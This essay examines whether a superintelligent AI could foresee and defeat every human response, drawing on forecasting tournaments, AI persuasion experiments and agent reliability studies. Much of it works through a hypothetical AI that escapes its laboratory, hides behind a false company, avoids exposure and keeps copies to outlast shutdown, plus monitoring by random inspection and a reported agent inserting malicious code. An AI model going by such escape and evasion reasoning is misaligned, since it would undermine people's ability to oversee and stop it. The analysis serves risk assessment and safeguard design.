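In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the group results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. They asked it to simulate how people would respond to the experimental materials. The experiments measured 476 effects, such as how far a message changed people's support for a policy. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and human forecasters did no better. The correlation was 0.90 in studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

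The correlation of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.197 for digital twins, but the two figures measure different things. Hewitt's team studied which messages move the average person most, while the twin study tested predictions of each person's answers. A correlation of 0.85 also doesn't establish how large the effects are, since a model that doubled every effect would have the same correlation. And participants were answering surveys shortly after reading a short text, with no consequences for a wrong answer.

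Predictions of average effects might be enough for an AI trying to influence millions of voters, but they are much less useful against a laboratory with three people on its night shift.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

Participants in forecasting tournaments predict public events, such as elections, interest rates and company deliveries. Some of these events depend on the combined choices of millions of people, and others on the decision of one official.

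ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. In its first comparison, in 2024, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that its system's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but described the benchmark as relatively easy.

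By July 2026 several systems had done the same, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning. It was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so the institute considers them a better test of judgement than its other questions, which it generates from databases of statistics.

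The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The institute compares them statistically with AI systems that later answered different questions, and warns that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, which they normally discuss and revise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes the point about the old baseline.

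Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting or copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price for each market question, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates that repeating the price shown would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50 percent scores about 50. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's baseline models reached 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't.

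Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in their instructions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both saw the market price, so copying it doesn't explain why they performed about equally well. But the results do show how much of everyone's score came from information that traders had already combined.

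Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and separately combined those of the ten professionals.

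*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a narrow human win that could easily have been chance. The humans did better on 64 percent of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result for the next season. In the table, a negative score means the humans did better, and zero would mean the teams did equally well.

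| Season | Bot team's average score against the human team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Good Judgment's July article cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals still led "by a large margin". The two latest seasons do not support that claim. The best individual humans may still be ahead of the best individual bots, since humans took the top four places in the summer's combined ranking, down from the top nine in the spring.

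Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) considers Cup results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests, though its author works with an AI forecasting company and thinks AI is now close to human performance.

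Live tournaments deserve more weight than tests on past events, where information about the outcome can leak into the model's research. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives another reason to distrust some earlier claims that models had matched human forecasters. On 177 past questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0999 against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The model beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities to correct for over- or underconfidence, a correction they did not make for the crowd.

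### Forecasts that depend on what the forecaster does

Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, but an AI in the shutdown story needs to predict what would happen under different conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually.

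Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. In the article's example, a bad economy may be more likely the year after the Democrats win an election, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, guards who receive a warning letter may be more likely to resign because managers send such letters to unhappy guards. If an AI sent a contented guard the same letter, the letter might have no effect.

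The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study the difference. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with an election. An AI can't reset the guard and try again either. It could rehearse on a model of him, but it would depend on the model being accurate about him in particular, and digital twins are bad at predicting specific individuals.

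Long-range forecasts and forecasts of AI progress also matter for the thought experiment. Modern AI systems are too new for anyone to have scored their forecasts over decades. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that their usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past, may work badly in that field.

### Changing people's minds

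Persuasion experiments measure how well an AI can influence people, whether or not it can predict what they will do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

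The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against it and looked at what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

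| Human persuaders | Change in attitude they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

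An AI that persuades by supplying more claims doesn't need to foresee how each person will respond, so this result fits the view that an AI could win without perfect prediction. It also shows that being persuasive on average is far from being able to control an individual. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans. More than half of the opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the proposal, even though changing their minds would have had no consequences for them.

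In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. This fading would matter little to an AI that needed someone's help for an evening, but one that needed years of loyalty would have to keep talking to them.

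### What is left of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Tournament results are consistent with this prediction, because the best systems have matched the best humans without clearly surpassing them. But AI would also have to match humans before it could far surpass them, and the bots' scores improved sharply between 2025 and 2026.

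How much more forecasting can improve depends on how much predictable structure remains in world events. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents Daniel Reeves's case that there is little room for improvement. In a study he co-wrote in 2010, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports results and 6 percent for film revenues. The remaining error may have been irreducible.

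The blog's author replies that small percentages can hide large improvements. A model given only which team was at home improved by 0.8 percentage points when it was also given the teams' records, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Sport is also unusually hard to predict, since leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even. He gives about a 70 percent chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best humans. Neither argument establishes how accurate forecasts of political events could become. Several more seasons of parity between AI and human forecasters, even with much better models, would be stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor than anything available now.

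Their other prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, now looks weaker. They had complained that people often give to charity without an AI's help, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment the AI beat both a control group and professional fundraisers. The participants gave up at most £1, for a cause that many of them may have been glad to support, so the experiment doesn't refute a prediction about people who stand to lose something important. But it removes one reason for believing the prediction, which is that skilled humans are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

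### Where better models help, and who has not been tested

Accuracy has risen fastest in predicting public events. A system can look up past cases, read far more news than a person can, and learn from thousands of questions whose answers are soon known. Better models have also improved predictions of a person's next choice in a familiar task, as Centaur and the Maia chess programs show.

Progress has been much slower on the differences between individuals. Hundreds of extra answers about a person barely improved a digital twin's accuracy on unfamiliar questions, and in the Fragile Families Challenge the choice of method made little difference. Neither finding sets a limit for a superintelligence, which might have a better model and far more intimate data. But these results show hardly any trend that could be extrapolated to predicting a particular guard almost perfectly.

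None of these studies gave people a reason to defy a forecast of their behaviour. The participants whose choices trained and tested Centaur had finished taking part before the model existed, as had the families in the challenge. Twin studies test whether the twin resembles the person, so they depend on people answering honestly. In forecasting tournaments, the officials and voters who decide the outcome rarely care what a bot has predicted. Hackenburg's participants had volunteered for a conversation and had no reason to treat the other party as an opponent.

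The nearest thing to a test of resistance is still penny-matching against a machine, with two options, many rounds and nothing at stake.

Researchers could adapt the twin studies by paying people for every answer that differed from their twin's forecast and showing the forecasts to only half of them. That half could defy the forecasts. The other half would know only that a forecast existed, like people facing an AI that keeps its predictions secret. If the twins predicted this second group no better than chance, an AI could not rely on secrecy alone. If the twins were nearly as accurate as before, people who tried to outwit such an AI would be more predictable than they felt.

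## What unmodelled variables do to a long plan

Forecasting studies mostly score forecasts of one event at a time, such as a person's next answer or the result of an election. A long plan needs many events to go right, including some that the planner never thought to forecast.

Suppose an AI has escaped from its laboratory and set up a company under a false name. It wants to fill a warehouse with its own servers, but it can't run them until a city planning official approves a large power connection. The AI has read her past decisions and estimates a 90 percent chance that she will approve the connection.

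### Why the official might refuse

She might refuse even though the AI's model of her is right. If she turns down one application in ten for reasons nobody can foresee, this may be one of them. The AI knows about this chance, so it can prepare for it, for example by applying in two cities at once.

The model might also contain the right factors but give them the wrong values. For example, the AI might have found ten of her decisions, nine of them approvals, when approvals make up only 70 percent of her decisions over her career. Reading more of her decisions would correct the mistake.

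The model might also lack a factor that matters. Suppose the official's sister works at the laboratory and mentioned over dinner that one of its AI systems had gone missing. The AI's model covers the size of the application, the state of the grid and the official's workload, but not her sister, who is an unmodelled variable. Observing another thousand of the official's decisions wouldn't reveal this variable, because her sister played no part in any of them. Sotala similarly lists data uncertainty and model uncertainty as separate limits on long-range prediction, along with the time available for computation.

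An intelligent planner knows that its model leaves things out, and it can lower its probabilities until they are calibrated. Doing so wouldn't reveal the sister, so the planner would expect trouble without knowing what kind.

To know how far to lower its probabilities, the AI needs a record of how similar forecasts turned out. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while psychiatrists, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Shanteau traced the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns the result, but an AI attempting its first escape has no earlier escapes to learn from.

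### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose the power connection is one of twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. For the plan to succeed 90 percent of the time, the AI would have to cut its failure rate from one step in 20 to about one in 190.

This calculation assumes that any failure ends the plan. If the AI can retry each failed step once, a step fails for good only when both attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the failure rate without a retry, and the whole plan then succeeds 95 percent of the time.

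Retrying is less useful if failures alert people. If half of all failures expose the AI and end the plan, and the other half allow one retry, each step succeeds with a probability of 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.95, or about 97.4 percent.

| What happens after a failure | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The plan ends | 95% | 36% |
| Half the failures end the plan, and the AI can retry the rest once | 97.4% | 59% |
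| The AI can always retry once | 99.75% | 95% |

The AI is equally good at each first attempt in all three rows, so the whole difference comes from what its mistakes cost.

### Steps that share a cause

Steps are independent if the result of one doesn't help you predict the results of the others. The steps of a real plan are rarely independent. All twenty might depend on the same false company name or the same model of how people behave.

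Suppose the AI's model of people is equally likely to be good or poor, and each step of a 20-step plan succeeds 99 percent of the time with a good model and 91 percent with a poor one. The average for a single step is 95 percent. The whole plan succeeds 82 percent of the time with the good model and 15 percent with the poor one, for an average of about 48 percent. That is higher than the 36 percent it would be if each step independently had a 95 percent chance of success, because the failures are concentrated in the cases where the model is poor. In the extreme case, every step works if the model is right and none works if it is wrong. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the plan then succeeds 95 percent of the time, however many steps it has.

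A shared cause also makes retrying less useful. An official who refused an application because of what her sister told her will probably refuse a second one too. If the AI can retry every failure once, its chance of success in the example with the good and poor models is about 92 percent, compared with 95 percent if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, retrying doesn't help at all.

Earlier successes can also make later steps harder, since each one leaves more invoices and more people who have heard of the company. If each success lowers the next step's chance of success by one percentage point, from 95 percent for the first step to 76 percent for the twentieth, the whole plan has about a 4 percent chance of succeeding.

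### AI agents on long tasks

AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated the length of task that each agent could complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need for it. The tasks that agents could complete 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter.

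Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying, its success rate will fall exponentially with the length of the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), an analysis of 10,664 runs, found that this kind of decline fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

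Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the curves Ord relied on can't show this. For example, the AI with a good or poor model of people has a 5 percent chance of failing at the first step. Most plans that survive twenty steps are ones where the model was good, so only a little over 2 percent of them would fail at a twenty-first. The risk seems to have fallen, although no individual plan has become safer.

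Zhao suggests running each task several times, because the extent to which runs of the same task succeed or fail together shows how much the tasks differ. He applied this to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In an earlier data set, the results for five leading models suggested that the risk of failure was not constant or falling. Those results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, and results from a later dataset varied with how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

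### A story in which only people are surprised

Someone who describes an AI that is always one step ahead also relies on a model, which includes only the human responses he has thought of. He may imagine that the official approves the connection, refuses it or asks for more documents, and give the AI a reply to each, but not imagine that she falls ill and her replacement drives out to look at the warehouse. Such a visit can't find the AI unprepared in his story, because he would have to think of it first, and then he could write a reply.

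Each detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less probable. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* explains that two things together are never more likely than either alone. A vice president is more likely to become president by any route than to do so because the president is removed from office, since she could also win an election. Similarly, "the AI gets its power connection" is at least as probable as "the AI gets its power connection by flattering an official who feels that nobody values her work".

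The storyteller can reasonably reply that the flattery was only an example, and that the AI needs just one of many possible routes to work. But one example doesn't show that the AI has an answer to everything people might do.

The AI in the story also repeatedly surprises people, while nothing they do surprises it. Suppose that ten things happen during the plan that neither side had considered, and that failing to cope with any one of them would stop the AI. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of coping with each, it will cope with all ten only about 35 percent of the time, whereas in the story it always does.

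Some of the things the storyteller left out would help the AI. A guard might sympathise with it, or the laboratory might have forgotten to close an old account. But the storyteller treats the AI's victory as certain, and a probability of 100 percent can only go down. If you had put the AI's chance at 10 percent because you couldn't see how it would get past the planning office, factors you hadn't considered might well raise it. Omitted factors are therefore a reason not to be certain that the AI will win or that it will lose, and they weaken the claim that it is bound to win much more than the claim that it is dangerous.

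The AI's own planning can suffer from a similar bias, since a plan may look best only because of what the model leaves out. Suppose two plans each have a 70 percent chance of success, and the AI's estimate for each is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten too low. If it chooses the plan with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 80 percent three times out of four and 60 percent otherwise. The average is 75 percent, five points too high, and comparing more plans makes the bias worse. The AI could correct for this by lowering its estimates, but again, it wouldn't know which factor it had missed.

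### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The article *multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and his chance on prediction markets was 75 percent, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25 percent.

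Yudkowsky blames this kind of mistake on several habits. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they should assume that all the earlier ones have gone well, but they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. People also forget that some stages may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had won so many delegates. And because people tend to choose middling probabilities, a sceptic can push the result as low as he likes by adding stages.

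The twenty-step calculation is open to the same objection. If you divide each step in two and give each half a 95 percent chance of success, the result falls from 36 to 13 percent, though the plan hasn't changed. An AI that has completed fifteen steps is also more likely to succeed than it was at the start. In the example with the good and poor models, fifteen successes without a retry raise the probability that the model is good from 50 to 78 percent. And the AI can skip the planning office if it finds a warehouse that already has enough power.

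The chance that every stage succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, provided each assumes success at the stages before it. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and advises against ever using it. Silver's mistake was in the numbers he multiplied. The article also allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised many people.

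Someone who wants to make an AI look unstoppable can keep adding alternative routes to its goal, just as a sceptic can keep adding stages. If the AI has ten independent routes and each has a 20 percent chance of working, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will work. But if all ten depend on the same internet connection, and that connection has a 20 percent chance of staying open, the AI's overall chance can't exceed 20 percent.

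### Changing the plan along the way

An AI doesn't have to fix all twenty steps in advance. It can prepare contingency plans for the responses it has thought of and change course when something else happens. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant who changed course during what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. His crew sprayed the fire, but the water had little effect. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and strangely quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about.

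The lieutenant didn't know about the basement, the most important feature of the house. But he knew what a kitchen fire should be like and noticed that this one was different. That was enough for him to get his crew out, even without understanding what had alarmed him.

But he did need a warning and a way out. The AI might notice that its approval is a week late, withdraw the application and try another city. But if the official has quietly called the police and keeps answering its emails as before, the AI may get no warning. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat them. The agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Those models are now out of date, but any planner would have trouble correcting a mistake that left no sign.

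The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, worked out how far the ability to change course can replace long-range forecasts. The planner in their model chooses a number in each period, such as how much a factory should produce. The best number keeps changing, and she loses more the further her choice is from it. The cost of changing her number rises with the square of the change, so moving by four at once costs 16 units, while four moves of one cost 4 units altogether. She therefore has a reason to look far ahead and start moving early.

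In each period the planner receives new forecasts of all the later ones. In a draft of their paper, Millner and Heyen (2018) give her a fixed amount of forecasting accuracy to divide between the near and the distant future. She puts most of it into the next one to four periods. Even if changing course is very expensive, she puts very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead. An event that is fifty periods away today will eventually be two periods away, and she will have a good forecast of it then.

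A planner who can't change the plan later has to look further ahead. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't switch a few months later if the weather is bad.

An AI buying servers at fluctuating prices is in much the same position as the factory. It can buy a few at a time, see what happens and adjust, so it has little need to predict next year's prices. Millner and Heyen's model assumes that the planner's actions don't affect her environment and that the damage from a mistake depends only on its size. Neither assumption holds when an AI deals with people who might stop it, because people react to what it does, and a small mistake that exposes it could end the plan. The model's planner also knows how accurate her forecasts are, so she never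 has to cope with an important factor that she has left out.

Their result is therefore most useful to an AI whose mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse. A clever AI would look for plans that allow only such mistakes, and a twenty-step calculation would then greatly exaggerate its difficulties. But it would still have to get through any steps it couldn't take gradually or undo, such as its first escape from the laboratory.

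### Surprises for the defenders

The claim that people could always switch off an AI is as exposed to unmodelled variables as the claim that the AI would always stop them. To shut it down, someone has to notice what it is doing, convince the person in charge, reach the switch and find that it works, and the AI must have no copies elsewhere. If each of these five conditions has an independent 95 percent chance of being met, the shutdown succeeds 77 percent of the time. The planners may also have left something out, such as a backup computer that a technician connected years ago and never recorded.

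One side may recover from these surprises more easily than the other, so they don't simply cancel out. As long as the AI depends on staying hidden in one warehouse, a single curious official could ruin its plan, even if people had missed several earlier clues. Once it has copies in many countries, it can lose several and continue, while people who overlook one copy may have to start again.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried, during one of the institute's cyber tests, to get malicious code into a real software project. A human maintainer caught and rejected the code. The institute had not expected behaviour this serious. One rejection can't show how often people would catch such attempts by present systems, and it is even weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

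## What the thought experiment can and cannot support

No AI could anticipate every human response if some people learn its forecasts and defy them, but that alone doesn't make the thought experiment useless. Physicists reason about frictionless planes, which don't exist either, though an idealisation that is harmless for one question can be misleading for another.

### Frictionless planes

A block sliding down a plane tilted at an angle θ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. On a 30-degree slope, the acceleration is 4.91 metres per second squared without friction, 4.82 if μ is 0.01, and 4.06 if μ is 0.1. The frictionless answer is therefore nearly right for a slippery plane, and a physicist who wants a more accurate one can include friction in the calculation.

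In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealisation. He thought the simplification was justified if restoring the missing details made the model fit the world better. In 2007 Michael Weisberg contrasted it with minimalist idealisation, in which a scientist keeps only the factors that make a difference and has no plan to restore the others. Either defence would justify assuming perfect prediction if an AI's forecasting errors mattered as little as friction does on a slippery plane.

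But removing a small factor can sometimes change the answer completely. In 1752 the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert showed that a body moving steadily through a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction, would meet no resistance. Air has very little viscosity, yet aeroplanes meet substantial resistance.

The thought experiment can't leave out forecasting errors when they are people's only chance of stopping the AI. For example, if the AI can run in only one of two places and has to choose first, people stop it exactly when it forecasts their response wrongly. Small errors also matter more in a long plan because they add up.

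### Changing the details

In her 1988 book *Real People*, Kathleen Wilkes criticised philosophers who study what makes someone the same person over time by imagining people who split in two like amoebae. She objected that they leave out most of the background, such as how often people split and whether they could see it coming, and that we can't assume the rest of human life would stay the same. The shutdown story has similar gaps. People who tell it seldom explain who controls the power supply, how quickly the AI can move, or whether people try one measure at a time or several at once.

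Daniel Dennett called thought experiments that work by prompting an intuition "intuition pumps". He didn't think they were all bad, but he recommended testing them by "turning the knobs", an idea he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. You change one detail at a time and see whether you still reach the same verdict.

Whether the AI survives a power cut can depend on its resources rather than its foresight. An AI with perfect foresight that runs on one machine in a locked room, with no way to influence anyone, will foresee the power cut and still lose. A mediocre forecaster with a thousand copies in different countries will probably survive, whether or not it saw the power cut coming.

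### An opponent who has read the plan

People who design security systems often assume a well-informed opponent. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, as long as the key remains secret. Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

A laboratory can use the same test on its safeguards by asking whether each would still work if the AI had read the plan. A hidden camera would probably fail this test, but a random inspection might pass. Suppose inspectors check one in ten of the AI's actions, chosen with random numbers the AI can't obtain, and recognise any sabotage they check. If the AI needs 20 actions to do serious damage, its chance of avoiding every inspection is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, even though it knows how the system works. If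 one action is enough, its chance is 90 percent, so the laboratory should check every action that could do serious damage by itself.

Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy knew the cipher system but not the key. If he had assumed the enemy had the key too, every cipher would have failed and he couldn't have compared them. The laboratory has the same problem if it assumes an AI that foresees the random numbers and can counter everything. A safeguard that would stop a well-informed AI 60 percent of the time then scores zero, the same as one that would stop it 5 percent of the time.

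The AI Futures Project draws a different lesson from worst-case reasoning, which is that people should avoid creating a hostile superintelligence in the first place, by giving AI systems goals compatible with their own. It compares such a superintelligence to the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, borrowing a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided everyone's possible enemies into Mossad and everybody else. In the joke, a good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. The project adds that even an intelligence agency with excellent computer security has to worry about whether its employees are spies.

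The comparison gives good reason to care about an AI's goals but little reason to neglect safeguards, since an agency that checks its employees' loyalty also locks its doors. The AI Futures Project itself values safeguards while AI is still close to human level, because they give people time to find something better.

### Plans that a clever person would see through

The thought experiment can also make people discard bad plans. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that in a typical film a ten-year-old could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess by making illogical moves that catch him off guard. They also cite *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked the language model GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options, and it listed many, including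 engineering a virus.

This use of the thought experiment requires only relative efficiency, and often less than that. If a laboratory plans to deceive an AI by pretending to obey it, the staff can ask a clever colleague to play the AI and look for signs of the pretence. If she sees through the plan in an afternoon, they shouldn't expect a superintelligence to fall for it. They don't need to know anything else about superintelligence to conclude this.

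The test works in only one direction. A plan that fools the colleague might not fool the AI. But her failure to find a flaw doesn't show that she missed one, and neither does the storyteller's confidence that the AI would find one.

### The step that fails

The storyteller goes further when he claims that no response could work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever people might do, a superintelligence would already have thought of it.
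2. For every response it has thought of, it has a counter.
3. So it has a plan that defeats every response.
4. So every response would fail.

The third line of the argument does not follow from the first two. The AI that can run in only one of two places satisfies the first two lines, but it has no single plan that beats every response.

The storyteller could repair the argument by adding one of three claims, none of which follows from the AI having thought of every response. The first is that the AI will see what people do and still have time to reply, which depends on its speed and resources. The second is that it will correctly forecast which response people will choose, but they can prevent this by choosing with a coin toss. The third is that one of its plans works against every response, in which case the storyteller should describe the plan.

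The second line is also doubtful, because an AI can foresee a response without being able to counter it. The storyteller hides this by waiting for someone to suggest a safeguard and then declaring that the AI foresaw it. He is certain to say this whether the safeguard would work or fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his declaration shouldn't change your estimate of the safeguard's chances.

### Winning by definition

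Some reviewers made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book doesn't justify its certainty. Max Harms defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He explained that the "It" in the title is a superintelligence that is capable of taking over the world and is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want.

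Collier answered that such a system can take over the world by definition, but that a misaligned superintelligence might not be capable of it. Success depends on how people and other AI systems respond as well as on the AI's intelligence. It might also require knowledge that the AI can't get by thinking alone. The biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering described in the book without many rounds of slow experiments.

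Harms's definition makes the title much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether the next system a company builds will be an "It".

Collier also objected to the book's story about Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer. The book calls the developer's safeguards "clever tricks" and contrasts them with the AI's "deep" capabilities. She thought the book settled the outcome by its choice of adjectives. Another participant in the discussion replied that the book gives real examples of safeguards failing. Companies had trained language models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around this training by asking in Portuguese. Collier responded that many other safeguards had worked. These examples are better evidence than adjectives, but they don't show what would happen with a far more capable system.

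### Whether anyone could test the assumption

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of building theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" that no observation could refute. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their main target is the claim that training gives AI systems alien goals. They think a credible theory should also make predictions about earlier systems, but they don't make the unreasonable demand for evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence.

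Their objection applies at least as well to the claim that a superintelligence would foresee everything, because no result from an existing system could count against that claim. If an AI fails to anticipate something, a believer can reply that it wasn't a superintelligence. If a safeguard works, the believer can say that it worked only because the AI was too weak.

A danger can be real before anyone has tested for it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project objects that people made a similar argument about Covid in early 2020. The virus was spreading exponentially in one city, and some commentators dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread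 equally well elsewhere. The comparison is a good reason to take precautions against an uncertain danger, but it doesn't support the storyteller's certainty that the precautions would fail.

A weaker claim, that a large enough advantage in intelligence defeats any safeguard, makes predictions about existing systems. Researchers could keep a safeguard and its defenders the same while testing it against increasingly capable AI attackers, each given a full description of the safeguard. If the claim is right, the safeguard should fail more often as the gap in capability widens, until it almost always fails. If some safeguards level off at a useful success rate, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for gaps of the size tested.

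### "The only winning move"

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people shouldn't try to outwit a superintelligence. On the book's website they write that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*. In practice, this means not building a superintelligence, and they want governments to enforce this everywhere.

The case against building a superintelligence depends on a substantial chance that its goals would be opposed to people's and on its having a large advantage if they were. It doesn't require the AI to predict people perfectly. The risk of building it is the probability that its goals would be opposed to people's, multiplied by the probability that it would win if they were. If the first probability is 50 percent and the AI is certain to win, the risk is 50 percent. If the AI has only a 90 percent chance of winning, the risk is 45 percent, and anyone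 who refuses to accept the first risk would probably refuse the second too.

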